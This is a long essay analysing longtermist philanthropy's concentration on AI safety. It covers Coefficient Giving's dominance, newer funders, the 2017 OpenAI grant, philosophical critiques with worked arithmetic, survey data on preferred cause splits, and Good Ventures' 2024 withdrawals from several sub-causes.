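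The members of Founders Pledge are entrepreneurs who promise part of their wealth to charity. The organization's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund supports work on nuclear weapons and war between great powers as well as AI and pandemics. Its Patient Philanthropy Fund, which opened in 2021, invests donations so that later trustees can spend them, perhaps decades or centuries from now.

The reasoning behind the patient fund differs most from Coefficient Giving's. Saving the money makes sense if the best opportunities may lie far in the future and investments grow faster than opportunities disappear. Someone who expects transformative AI within five years would want to spend most of it before then. Longtermists who expect transformative AI much later can use the fund as an alternative to both AI work and present-day broad work, leaving the choice of what to fund to people who will know more. But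 the fund is very small compared with Coefficient Giving's AI budget.

### Who is bringing new money?

The mid-2026 digest forecast that other funders' AI safety giving would grow severalfold in 2026. It covered the funds above, some large newcomers and a few organisations that were increasing their spending.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, planned to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026. Its causes include life sciences, the economic effects of AI, support for communities and "AI resilience", which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. The digest's guess was that about $250 million would go to AI safety. The foundation isn't a longtermist funder, since many of its aims concern the present or near future. It may also pay for pandemic defences under an AI heading, which makes it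 harder to add up grants by cause.

Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, works on AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems, cooperation between advanced AI systems, animal welfare and democracy. Only some of this work is longtermist. Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt fund, supports academic research in several fields, including AI safety.

| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Longtermist? |
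|---|---|---|---|
| Longview | $60 million | $350 million | Largely, though its clients' aims vary |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | No |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Partly |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Yes |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | No |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $20 million | Depends on the donors who use it |

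These forecasts total $770 million, compared with $135 million in 2025, while Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion to AI. The forecasts are shaky, partly because the digest calculated Longview's figure by doubling the growth in the total on Longview's website between the end of 2025 and June 2026, so one exceptional gift would count twice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figure is the midpoint of its planned spending on everything, including climate change and animals. Some money may also appear in two rows.

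Other new funding goes only to AI work. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a joint funding call with Macroscopic, offered around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which JueYan Zhang started in 2023, fills urgent gaps in the same field. A donor can support either without holding any particular view of the far future.

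Staff and founders of AI companies may eventually give far more. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Coefficient Giving was preparing for new donors but thought it unclear how much money would arrive, or when. Such a pledge also doesn't commit the donor to a cause. People who made their money in AI may know its risks unusually well, but their fortunes depend on the companies whose products they would be judging.

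Broad work has at least one new source of funding, the Epistemics Fund. Its sponsor is Ought, a nonprofit that developed an AI research assistant. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* invites applications, and applicants also enter the general round on the same platform. Like Coefficient Giving's former forecasting fund, the Epistemics Fund could help in many fields.

### How independent are these choices?

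The main longtermist funders have never been very separate, so any agreement among them on AI gives a newcomer less reason to take that conclusion seriously than if each had studied the question separately. Beckstead worked at Open Philanthropy before he ran the Future Fund. The Future Fund then gave Longview $15 million for its own grantmaking, and Open Philanthropy helped fund the Long-Term Future Fund. Anthropic's founders, who may become major donors, include Amodei and Olah, two of the three technical advisers Karnofsky relied on in 2016.

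The Survival and Flourishing Fund also draws its recommenders from the field it funds. Two of its 2025 recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI. This doesn't mean they steered money to their employer. The 2021 round's rules barred recommenders from funding organisations in which they had a conflict of interest, and in 2025 nearly all of MIRI's money came from a track on which neither man sat. But someone who has spent years on AI risk is likely to find AI applications persuasive, whoever submits them.

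One recommender in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2021 round, who was not an effective altruist, later described how much the movement's assumptions had shaped it. The fund has no formal connection with effective altruism, but most of the round's $9.6 million went to organisations that used the movement's name in their applications. Applicants did better if recommenders already knew them and if their plans fitted a familiar cause. There was also more money than promising projects, so an organisation that passed a basic test could get a large grant without anyone thinking it was the best in its field. This is one participant's account of one round, but it suggests that the recommenders' network influenced which projects they noticed and how they judged them.

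Lightcone Commons now brings several funders onto the same platform. Its first money came from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs it, helped develop software for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommended $1.3 million for the nonprofit in 2025. According to Lightcone Commons, donors can see all the applications and almost all the evaluations before committing money, and those who like the same project split the cost. This should save work and help good projects get funded. But donors who read the same evaluations are more likely to agree and to make the same mistakes.

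Funders' choices can be much weaker evidence when the funders follow each other than when they decide independently. Suppose a careful funder would choose AI 80% of the time if AI were the best cause, and 40% of the time if it weren't. If the two possibilities start out equally likely, seeing one funder choose AI raises the chance that AI is best to 67%. If five funders choose AI independently, the chance rises to 97%, because each choice doubles the odds. But if four of them follow the first, it stays at 67%. The real funders fall somewhere in between, since they share sources but also do work of their own.

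Funders also disagree about which AI work to support, which a single AI category hides. Tallinn's priorities include legal liability for AI developers, speed limits on development and off-switches, while much of Coefficient Giving's recent money has gone to technical research. Two funders can therefore agree that AI matters most and still doubt the value of each other's grants. Beckstead's fund shows that people from the same circle can also divide their money very differently between causes, at least when they have a lot of it and few AI safety organisations can use large grants.

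## Is the concentration on AI a mistake?

The usual criticisms don't show that AI should stop being the largest longtermist cause, but some do show that longtermists have spread their money badly. They have spent very little on broad work chosen for the sake of the far future. Within AI, they have focused much more on preventing a catastrophe than on the kind of world that would follow if they succeeded. One early grant to OpenAI may have done harm.

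### Choosing the wrong danger

The EA Forum entry on broad and narrow work has two more examples like Beckstead's novel-reader, who would have wasted his time drafting telephones. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, imagines an altruist in 1800 who knows nothing of game theory, computing or most of modern economics. If he bets on the specific issue that will matter most centuries later, he will almost certainly choose wrongly, but he might correctly guess that world peace, better institutions and wisdom would help. The essayist Gwern Branwen imagines a man in England in 1500 who decides that preventing humanity's destruction is the most important task, and so spends his life studying the Devil and the Apocalypse. He would have done more to prevent extinction by helping the economy grow or making a scientific discovery.

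Branwen's example is more uncomfortable for longtermists, because the man in it shares their view of what matters and is wrong only about where the danger lies.

Ord's first reply is that most existential risk now comes from technologies developed since about the middle of the twentieth century. This answers Branwen fairly well, because an AI safety researcher can test a working system for deception, whereas the man in 1500 could not examine the Devil. The reply is weaker against Tomasik, since a funder can know that the danger comes from some recent technology without knowing which one. A careful donor in 1950 would probably have picked nuclear weapons. Open Philanthropy ranked AI behind biosecurity in early 2015 and ahead of it a year later. A funder whose ranking can change that fast has good reason to keep some money in work that would help against several technologies. It has less reason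 to fund schools, because it is trying to see a few decades ahead rather than two or five centuries.

His second reply, that broad work already receives tens of thousands of times as much money, depends on which money counts. Suppose targeted work gets $100 million a year and broad work gets 20,000 times as much, or $2 trillion, spent on schools, universities, laboratories and government. Nearly all of that comes from people who aren't thinking about the far future. Some of it still pays for what a longtermist would have chosen, and only that part makes a longtermist's own broad grant less necessary.

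| Share of general spending that a longtermist would have chosen | Amount | Compared with targeted work |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | $2 trillion | 20,000 times as much |
| 1% | $20 billion | 200 times as much |
| 1 in 20,000 | $100 million | The same |
| 1 in 100,000 | $20 million | One-fifth as much |

Nobody has measured this share. It must be large for ordinary schooling and basic science, since children learn to read whatever taxpayers' motives are. Ord is right that a foundation's few million dollars would hardly matter in those areas. The share is probably tiny for research on topics such as how governments should make decisions in an unprecedented catastrophe.

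The evidence is better on what longtermists themselves funded. In 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), co-founder Benjamin Todd estimated how effective altruists divided their money in 2019, mostly by averaging Open Philanthropy's grants over three years. By his estimate, $40 million of the $416 million total went to AI, $41 million to biosecurity, and $1.8 million to a category called "other long term". Todd found almost no money for broad longtermist work such as better institutional decision-making, because Open Philanthropy "doesn't fund it" and he knew of no other effective altruist donor giving it more than $1 million a year. He guessed that fewer than 100 people were trying to work on it or on preventing conflict between great powers.

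Within longtermist funding, broad work was neglected. Todd's count slightly exaggerates this because he listed another $26 million for community building and research on priorities separately, and some of those grants were broad in how they were meant to have an impact. The Future Fund also narrowed the gap for a few months in 2022.

Ord's ratio, published in 2020, has probably shrunk too. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $1.15 billion to AI and biosecurity in 2026, about 14 times what Todd counted for the two causes in 2019. If other targeted spending has grown at a similar rate, the ratio has fallen from "tens of thousands" to thousands.

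Ord's replies therefore justify putting targeted work first and ignoring most of what governments already fund, but they don't justify giving almost nothing to broad projects that nobody else would pay for.

### Depending on a forecast

If a funder makes 200 AI grants that all assume transformative AI is close, and that assumption is wrong, a large part of the portfolio can become less valuable at once. If the grants were in unrelated fields, the funder could expect some of its mistakes to cancel out.

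The forecast could also be far off. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, thinks there is a reasonable chance that AI will still not surpass people ten years from now, even after the world has devoted as much of its economy to AI as it feasibly can. Much of the recent progress has come from rapidly growing investment, so once that growth had to slow, the chance of a breakthrough in any given year would fall a lot. A funder that expected transformative AI in 2030 and was still waiting in 2036 might then have to wait decades.

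Oehlsen says most of Coefficient Giving's AI work would be worth doing anyway. She didn't say which grants she meant, but the spending she described in the Coefficient Giving post varies a good deal in how well it fits that claim.

| Spending | Worth it if transformative AI is decades away? |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's measurements of AI progress | Yes, since a record of progress becomes more useful as it gets longer |
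| An institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety | Yes, since they would have time to learn the field |
| Redwood Research's work on controlling AI systems | Partly, if the methods carry over to systems built differently |
| Computing power for experiments on today's models | Mostly no, since the models will be obsolete and computing will probably be cheaper |
| Higher salaries to attract experienced people now | Mostly no, since training new people would cost less |
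| Zabel's team planning for AI within a few years | No, except as insurance |

Faster grantmaking means less scrutiny, another drawback that only short timelines justify. A typical grant now needs the active approval of just one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Unless a delay of three months might matter, it would be worth waiting for a second sceptical colleague to review the grant.

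The best defence of acting on the forecast is that the two mistakes aren't equally bad. A funder that prepares for AI in 2030 and is decades too early has wasted money, though other donors may replace some of it. If it prepares for 2060 and AI arrives in 2030, no later grant can make up for the work it failed to fund. This is a strong reason to fund a lot of AI work early, even for someone who doubts the forecast. But it doesn't settle how much to fund, because the same argument applies to a pandemic in 2030, and a funder can't prepare fully for everything. The dependence on forecasts is a better objection to the size and pace of the 2026 expansion than to the AI programme itself.

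### The OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy's largest early AI grant went to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory that was trying to build AI. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million in general support over three years, about a seventh of everything it gave to AI through 2021.

According to Open Philanthropy (2017), the case for the grant depended more on the partnership that came with it than on the money. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, careful study of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

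OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal. Open Philanthropy's staff thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence over events than any group that only studied the risks. They also thought it was very hard to plan ten or more years ahead, and preferred to be able to react to whatever happened. In that respect the grant resembled broad work, although any benefit depended on a single company.

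OpenAI initially emphasised distributing AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought laboratories might one day need to keep some breakthroughs secret to prevent misuse. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear remaining disagreement between them, but expected that others might appear.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed on the page that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, advised it on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties mattered to the decision because Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers' views in judging that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two laboratories most worth getting close to. At least two of those advisers worked at OpenAI. The disclosure allowed outsiders to take this into account, but Open Philanthropy still lacked an independent opinion.

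Within weeks, Hoffman (2017) criticized the grant to OpenAI in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He calculated that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if OpenAI didn't much need the money, it must have been getting something else, most obviously a public endorsement as a safety project from a respected funder worried about AI risk.

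A participant in a later forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, didn't think OpenAI had been selling anything. They said that young organisations often give board seats to their main backers, and that Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, had simply invited Open Philanthropy to join in. That may be right, but an endorsement is just as valuable to an organisation that didn't seek one. Another comment pointed out that it is hard to tell what difference any board member makes, and that legal restrictions might prevent people from sharing what they know.

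Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would become extraordinarily important, which is also why the grant could have done serious damage. If OpenAI's success brought dangerous AI closer or set off a race between companies, anyone who helped it recruit researchers or gain public trust shares some responsibility. The money probably made little difference to the pace of AI development, since OpenAI had other large sources of funding. The endorsement and Karnofsky's years on the board could each have had a much larger effect, in opposite directions, and outsiders cannot tell which effect was greater.

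This is a problem for hits-based giving, which assumes that a failed grant costs only money. If one grant in ten does 10 units of good and the other nine do nothing, the total is 10 units of good. But if two of those nine each do 5 units of harm, the total is zero, and the funder might still remember the programme for its one success.

Broad work can do harm as well. Better forecasts help people with bad aims, and faster economic growth may bring dangerous inventions sooner. But a grant is most likely to do serious harm when it strengthens someone building a dangerous technology, and most of Coefficient Giving's recent AI money has gone to groups that study, measure or restrain AI. The objection is strongest against grants to AI developers. It also applies, though less strongly, to training programmes, because people who learn how AI systems work can take jobs making them more powerful.

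### How good would the future be?

Preventing extinction is worth a great deal only if the future would be good. MacAskill starts from this premise in a series of essays for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* distinguishes two factors. "Surviving" is the chance that humanity avoids a future with almost no value. "Flourishing" is how good the future would be if humanity avoids that outcome, as a share of the best feasible future. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) multiplies the two to approximate the future's value.

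In MacAskill's illustration, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and if it survives, its future will be 10% as good as it could be. Removing all the risk would gain 2% of the value of the best possible future (20% × 10%). Making the surviving future perfect would gain 72% (80% × 90%), or 36 times as much. Raising the quality of the future from 10% to just 12.5% would be as good as removing all the risk.

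The next table has three of his pairs of numbers, followed by a pair for someone who thinks a surviving humanity would do nearly as well as it could.

| Chance of surviving | Quality of the future if humanity survives | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from perfecting the future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 65% | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 1.9 |
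| 80% | 90% | 18% | 8% | 0.4 |

The argument depends on how close a good society would come to the best possible future. MacAskill thinks that a society like ours, but without its worst faults and with plenty of everything people want, might still be only a small fraction as good as the best future. Many people would call that society close to ideal, so they would put humanity's survival first.

He also argues that survival is less valuable than it looks. In a world that narrowly escapes catastrophe, people are probably managing other things badly too. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. If somebody's work prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run. The future it saves is then worth 1.9% on average, about a fifth of the 10% the funder might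 have assumed.

The case for working on the quality of the future is stronger because so few people fund it. Most people don't want to die, so they will pay to reduce the danger once they believe in it, but hardly anyone will pay to ensure that people settle distant star systems fairly. MacAskill guesses that improving the quality of the future is 10 to 100 times as neglected as ensuring survival, and about 100 times as large a problem.

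Multiplying these figures makes the next dollar 1,000 to 10,000 times as valuable there, if it achieves as much progress. Yet he concludes only that the two kinds of work are in the same ballpark, which is much easier to accept than his multipliers. He is more cautious because he doubts that the work is as tractable. A company or foundation can stockpile masks or pay for alignment research on its own, but rights for AI systems and rules for space would need laws, perhaps international ones, and people may oppose them out of self-interest. Some of the questions will come up only after AI has changed the world a great deal, by which time early work may be irrelevant. New fields also take years to become useful, so the work looks better if very capable AI is at least three years away.

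He recommends that people and money spread across more problems, including the risk that a small group uses AI to seize power, the character that companies give their AI systems, and the welfare of those systems. He would like about 15% of effective altruists to work mainly outside the movement's established causes for now, rising to 30% or more. But he admits that these fields can't yet absorb many people, much as AI safety and biosecurity couldn't around 2014.

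Nearly all the new problems on his list concern AI. He is therefore criticising which AI work longtermists fund, and a donor who agreed with him might spend even more on AI. Some money already goes to these problems through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's track on concentrated power and Longview's fund for digital minds. There is still a good case for spending several times more on them, beginning with small grants to find out what anyone can do about them.

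### Whose values and whose arithmetic?

Existential risk researchers Carla Zoe Cremer, at Oxford, and Luke Kemp, at Cambridge, made a more basic complaint about their own field. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that its leading ideas come from a "techno-utopian approach" with three parts: the hope that technology will turn people into something better, the aim of creating as much wellbeing as possible, and an overriding concern for the far future. They found these ideas in the field's best-known books and thought that Karnofsky's essays on the most important century strongly echoed them.

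Few people hold all three beliefs. In one survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, under a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the much wider family of views that includes the second belief. The beliefs also affect what counts as a disaster. Under an influential definition by Bostrom, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches the highest feasible level of technology. If people lived well and fairly on Earth for a billion years without reaching that level, this would fall in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone.

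Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unpopular view may still be correct. A funder can also reply that small groups often specialise in what others neglect, and that the rest of the world's charity reflects more common values. But the best reply is that nobody needs these beliefs to worry about AI, since a person who has never thought about space settlement can still want to avoid a catastrophe that kills their children.

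Cremer and Kemp's criticism of methods is more useful to a funder. Longtermists usually divide risks by what starts the disaster, such as AI, a pathogen or a nuclear weapon. Cremer and Kemp point to alternatives, including one that also considers what makes humanity vulnerable and who is exposed, and another that classifies disasters by the vital system they threaten and how the damage spreads. A funder using these approaches would notice that many disasters could interrupt the food supply, a problem that ALLFED works on and that doesn't fit neatly into the usual programmes. Cremer and Kemp calculated that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million to AI, $99 million to biosecurity and $37 million to other work on global catastrophic risks. Sorting by vulnerability might not have changed the amount for AI much, but it would have given the spending on other risks a clearer purpose.

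They also want the public to have a say in the field's policy recommendations, through surveys and organised deliberation. That would be a reasonable requirement for a plan to slow down or speed up a technology everyone will live with, but it would be less helpful in choosing between two laboratories.

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts much of the longtermists' moral outlook for the sake of argument but disputes their arithmetic. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that people who think existential risk is very high should usually value reducing it less as a result.

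Removing this century's extinction risk can be worth the same whether the risk is high or low, because a higher risk gives a funder more to prevent but leaves less of a future to save. Suppose every century that humanity survives is equally valuable, and the risk of extinction is 20% in each century forever. If humanity gets through this century, it can expect to last five centuries in total (1 ÷ 20%), so removing this century's risk gains one century (20% × 5). If the risk is 1% per century, humanity can expect to last 100 centuries once it gets through this one, and removing this century's risk again gains one century (1% × 100).

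The figures are astronomical again if the danger is temporary, an idea longtermists call the time of perils. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one, removing this century's risk gains 2,000 centuries on average (20% × 10,000). In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) finds that the arguments for this idea that don't appeal to AI are too weak.

Risk could fall and stay low if very capable AI helped humanity control every other danger. If that is the only good reason to expect risk to stay low, the longtermist case for preventing pandemics or nuclear war also depends on AI. Thorstad's criticism may then weaken the case for these alternatives more than the case for AI spending.

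In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) adds that longtermists often confuse the risk over all of history with the risk in one period, overlook the other dangers that would remain, and neglect how populations change. The first mistake is easy to make because the numbers seem so small. To have even a one-in-a-million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would have to keep its average risk below about 1 in 700,000 per century, which no grant made today can guarantee.

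Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, disagrees and defends the basic argument, in which the future might contain about 10⁵² people. With numbers that large, a funder doesn't need to be confident that the danger is temporary. In the example above, even a 1% chance that it is temporary would be worth 20 centuries. But the smaller that chance gets, the closer the argument comes to Pascal's Mugging, which Karnofsky refused to rely on.

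A donor can check how much the case for AI grants depends on the far future by counting only people alive today. There are about 8 billion of them, and if they have 40 years left on average, they would lose 320 billion years of life in an event that killed everyone. At GiveWell's 2016 estimate of about $100 per year of life, $1 billion spent on malaria nets would save 10 million years. $1 billion in AI grants would match that if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by about 1 in 32,000.

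It isn't absurd to hope that good AI grants could achieve that, but it is a much harder test than the one longtermists set. At Cotra's bar of $200 trillion per world saved, $1 billion lowers the risk by only 1 in 200,000, which would do about a sixth as much for people now alive as the nets. So if Thorstad's arguments hold, AI work is still a serious competitor to global health, but longtermists can't justify the claim that it is thousands of times better.

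### What effective altruists would choose

Surveys of preferred splits suggest that AI once received less money than the movement thought it should, and that the largest funder has since caught up. Todd compared his 2019 estimates with answers from attendees of a 2020 meeting of leading figures in effective altruism. To combine money with labour, he valued a year of a committed person's work at $100,000, which he thought could be wrong by a factor of ten.

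| Cause | Estimated share of money and labour, 2019 | Leaders' preferred share, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Global poverty | 30% | 9% |
| Community building, rationality and research on priorities | 17% | 23% |
| AI | 13% | 28% |
| Animal welfare | 12% | 8% |
| Biosecurity | 8% | 9% |
| Other global catastrophic risks | 5% | 4% |
| Broad longtermist work | 1% | 9% |

AI had the largest shortfall in percentage points, but broad longtermist work had the largest proportional shortfall, since the leaders wanted to give it about nine times its estimated share. Half of the respondents wanted to give broad work between 5% and 14%. Todd thought the first grants should explore whether any broad work deserved much more money, since there was no proven approach to expand.

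Todd noted that many of the people at the meeting came from longtermist organisations, which may have raised the figures for both AI and broad longtermist work. A reader of the forum version, *How are resources in EA allocated across issues?*, wrote in 2024 that treating leaders' opinions as the ideal "hasn't really aged well".

Leaders surveyed later gave AI almost the same share. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* reports the answers of 25 people at a similar meeting. On average, they wanted 45.2% of the movement's resources to go to longtermist causes, including 26.8% for AI and 8.2% for biosecurity. Answers for AI ranged from about 5% to about 45%. The organisers had chosen that year's guests partly for their knowledge of branding and funding, and gave them 30 minutes for the whole survey. The guests were less inclined than those of 2023 to promote AI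 safety above the movement's other ideas, but Rethink Priorities cautions that this may reflect a different guest list.

The wider membership is a little less longtermist. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, by Pedersen and Moss, used about 1,850 responses from people who chose to take part. Respondents would give about 35% to longtermist causes, 37% to causes that help people in the near term and 24% to animals. Those who described themselves as highly engaged would give longtermist causes 38.9%, and the rest 29.7%. Engagement may change people's minds, or people who dislike the movement's priorities may become less involved. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and it misses anyone who has left.

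By 2025 about a third of Coefficient Giving's money went to AI, somewhat above the 27–28% that both groups of leaders preferred. The leaders' figures were for the whole movement's money and labour, so the movement had not necessarily exceeded them. Many other donors give only to global health, so one large funder could reasonably give a larger share to AI. The commitments planned for 2026 would raise Coefficient Giving's share much further.

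Broad longtermist work has had no comparable growth. At the leaders' figure of 9%, it would have received about $90 million of Coefficient Giving's 2025 funding. Coefficient Giving's closest equivalent to such work, the Abundance and Growth Fund, averages $40 million a year, mainly for nearer-term benefits.

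## What follows when one funder supplies most of the money?

A field can suffer from having one main funder even if AI deserves the money and the funder picks its grants well. Applicants plan their work around what the funder likes. If the funder turns a project down, the project's founders have no other funder of that size to ask. And if the funder stops funding a subject, everyone working on it loses most of their income at about the same time.

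Suppose each funder wrongly rejects 30% of good projects. With one funder, 30 of every 100 good projects get no money. With three funders who judge independently, only about 3 get none (30% × 30% × 30%). But extra funders also give bad projects more chances. If each funder wrongly accepts 10% of bad projects, one funder funds 10 of every 100, while three fund about 27 (1 − 0.9³). More funders are therefore a clear gain for most research, where a failure only wastes money, but riskier for something like a political campaign, where one group's mistake can hurt everyone else.

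Small donors can't easily replace a large one that leaves. Todd wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (2024) that Good Ventures often supplies 80% of an AI safety organisation's budget. If it left, the other donors would have to give five times as much as before to keep the organisation the same size.

### How large is the share?

Estimates of Open Philanthropy's share of AI safety funding vary widely, mainly because people disagree about what else to count. For 2023, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* attributes about $46 million to Open Philanthropy, $30 million to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4.3 million to the Long-Term Future Fund. Open Philanthropy supplied about 57% of the three funders' total. The post also lists roughly $65 million from other sources, about half of it the cost of safety teams inside AI companies. Including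 that money lowers Open Philanthropy's share to about 32%.

In December 2024, Todd estimated that Good Ventures supplied over 50% of philanthropic money for AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) suggests a much larger total. It estimates that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety, of which Open Philanthropy's $168 million would be 22–37%.

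| Year | Funder's AI money | Compared with | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $46 million | Three main funders | 57% | *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* |
| 2023 | $46 million | Those funders, companies, universities and others | 32% | *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* |
| 2024 | No figure | AI safety philanthropy | Over 50% | Todd |
| 2024 | $168 million | AI safety philanthropy, counted more widely | 22–37% | Coefficient Giving |
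| 2025 | $400 million | Funders in the digest | 72% | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| 2026 | $1 billion expected | Funders in the digest | 56% | *AI safety funder bulletin* |

Each row uses its own definition, so together they don't form a trend, but the last two are comparable. They suggest that the share falls while the amount more than doubles.

Nobody publishes a similar count for longtermist funding as a whole. Moore's rough estimate implies that Coefficient Giving spent about $500 million on catastrophic risks in 2025, while the digest's other funders gave about $154 million to AI safety. That would put Coefficient Giving's share at about three-quarters, or somewhat less if the other funders' grants outside AI were included. Its share was probably lower in 2022, because the FTX Future Fund had made about $132 million in grants and investments by June of that year.

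### What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024

Good Ventures announced in June 2024 that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and would not enter new causes for the time being. The cuts came to less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said rapid expansion had "stretched us too thin" because its leaders had to spend time on each new subject. It made the decision itself rather than leaving it to Open Philanthropy's staff, and accepted that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities.

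Even 5% of Open Philanthropy's giving is a lot of money in this field. Its total giving had passed $750 million a year, so the cuts could have been as large as $37 million. That is about twice what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave away in its main round that year, which was about $19 million.

Good Ventures did not publish a list of the subjects, but readers named some of them in the comments on *An update from Good Ventures*. In that post, Berger (2024) apologised to grantees for the surprise and called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk. Todd later described other gaps in his own categories. *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a discussion from later in 2024, includes an account from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that had relied on Good Ventures' money for much of its animal work.

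| Subject | Who lost or lacked money | Who helped |
|---|---|---|
| Farmed insects, shrimp and wild animals | Rethink Priorities | The Navigation Fund, for insect work through 2026 |
| Digital minds | Rethink Priorities, by its own guess | Donors with short-term money only |
| The "rationality" community around the website LessWrong | Lightcone Infrastructure, MIRI | The Survival and Flourishing Fund, in part |
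| Republican-leaning think tanks | Foundation for American Innovation | Unclear |
| High school outreach | Non-Trivial | Nobody had filled a $1 million gap by December 2024 |

Todd saw the effects as a recommender in one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds. He guessed that groups in the excluded categories could apply for only about a quarter of the philanthropic money in AI safety, and that they had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as other applicants to get a grant. The fund gave more than the $5–15 million it had planned for that round because so many good projects needed money, but it still couldn't fill all the gaps.

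Moskovitz gave his own reasons in the comments on Berger's post, where he asked people to quote him instead of paraphrasing. He called "PR risk", which many readers took to be his motive, "an unnecessarily narrow mental frame" and said he also had to ration "energy, attention, stress, political influence". He was willing to accept "anxiety about potential retribution from our national political work", but had "less conviction" about insect welfare. He wrote of the rationality community, "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore", and said this held "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value).

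These are ordinary reasons to stop giving, and nobody could fairly demand that he keep funding work he doesn't want to defend. But no other donor of his size could take over, so his limited patience restricted what the whole field could study.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure and had lost funding, argued that the change amounted to a blacklist of methods and associations and would discourage people from following an argument to an unpopular conclusion. Moskovitz accepted part of this, saying "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", but said he hadn't intended it and would try to reduce it. Habryka also said Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from building Lightspeed Grants, which he had designed to attract more large donors. Another participant in *An update from Good Ventures* had met people who treated Open Philanthropy's split between causes as a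 research finding and copied it in their own giving.

It was harder to establish whether politics had affected the grants. In the discussion of lost funding, Habryka said that Open Philanthropy was very hesitant to fund anything that looked right-wing. One reader flatly denied this, and another listed past grants to the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank with libertarian origins, and to a criminal justice project of the American Conservative Union. The American Conservative Union grant dated from 2021, so it is weak evidence of policy after the withdrawals. Coefficient Giving's 2025 appeal for new donors gives conservative policy groups as an example of promising work that Good Ventures might not support, which largely settles the question for AI.

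In October 2025 Good Ventures partly changed its mind and became willing to consider funding work on digital minds, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy and some research on humanity's long-run future. This helps anyone who was still working on those subjects, but a researcher who took another job in 2024 may not come back. One commenter had pointed out that when a funder leaves a whole subject at once, the effect is like a mass layoff, because everyone who loses funding then asks the same few donors for help.

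### Would an independent billion be worth more?

Early in 2024, before the withdrawals, Todd talked to more than 25 people, mostly senior managers and researchers working on catastrophic risks. Afterwards, he thought it plausible that $1 billion in a foundation independent of Open Philanthropy could be worth several times as much as the same sum added to Open Philanthropy. He didn't calculate this, but his later estimates can be used to check it roughly.

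Suppose that groups Good Ventures won't fund get $20 million a year from everyone else, and that the next dollar does three times as much good at those groups as at Open Philanthropy. A new foundation gives them $1 billion over 20 years, or $50 million a year. If returns are logarithmic, the advantage disappears once the groups' income has tripled to $60 million. The first $40 million the foundation gives each year does as much good as about $66 million at Open Philanthropy (60 × ln 3), and the other $10 million does no more good than it would there. In total, the $50 million does as much good as about $76 million at Open Philanthropy, or about 1.5 times as much as the same $50 million would do there.

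The result depends on the size of the initial advantage and how fast returns fall. The table covers both ends of Todd's range, using the logarithmic curve and the curve Open Philanthropy used for GiveWell, on which returns fall more slowly.

| Advantage of the first dollar | Logarithmic returns | GiveWell model (η = 0.375) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.04 times as valuable overall | 1.15 times |
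| 3 times | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |

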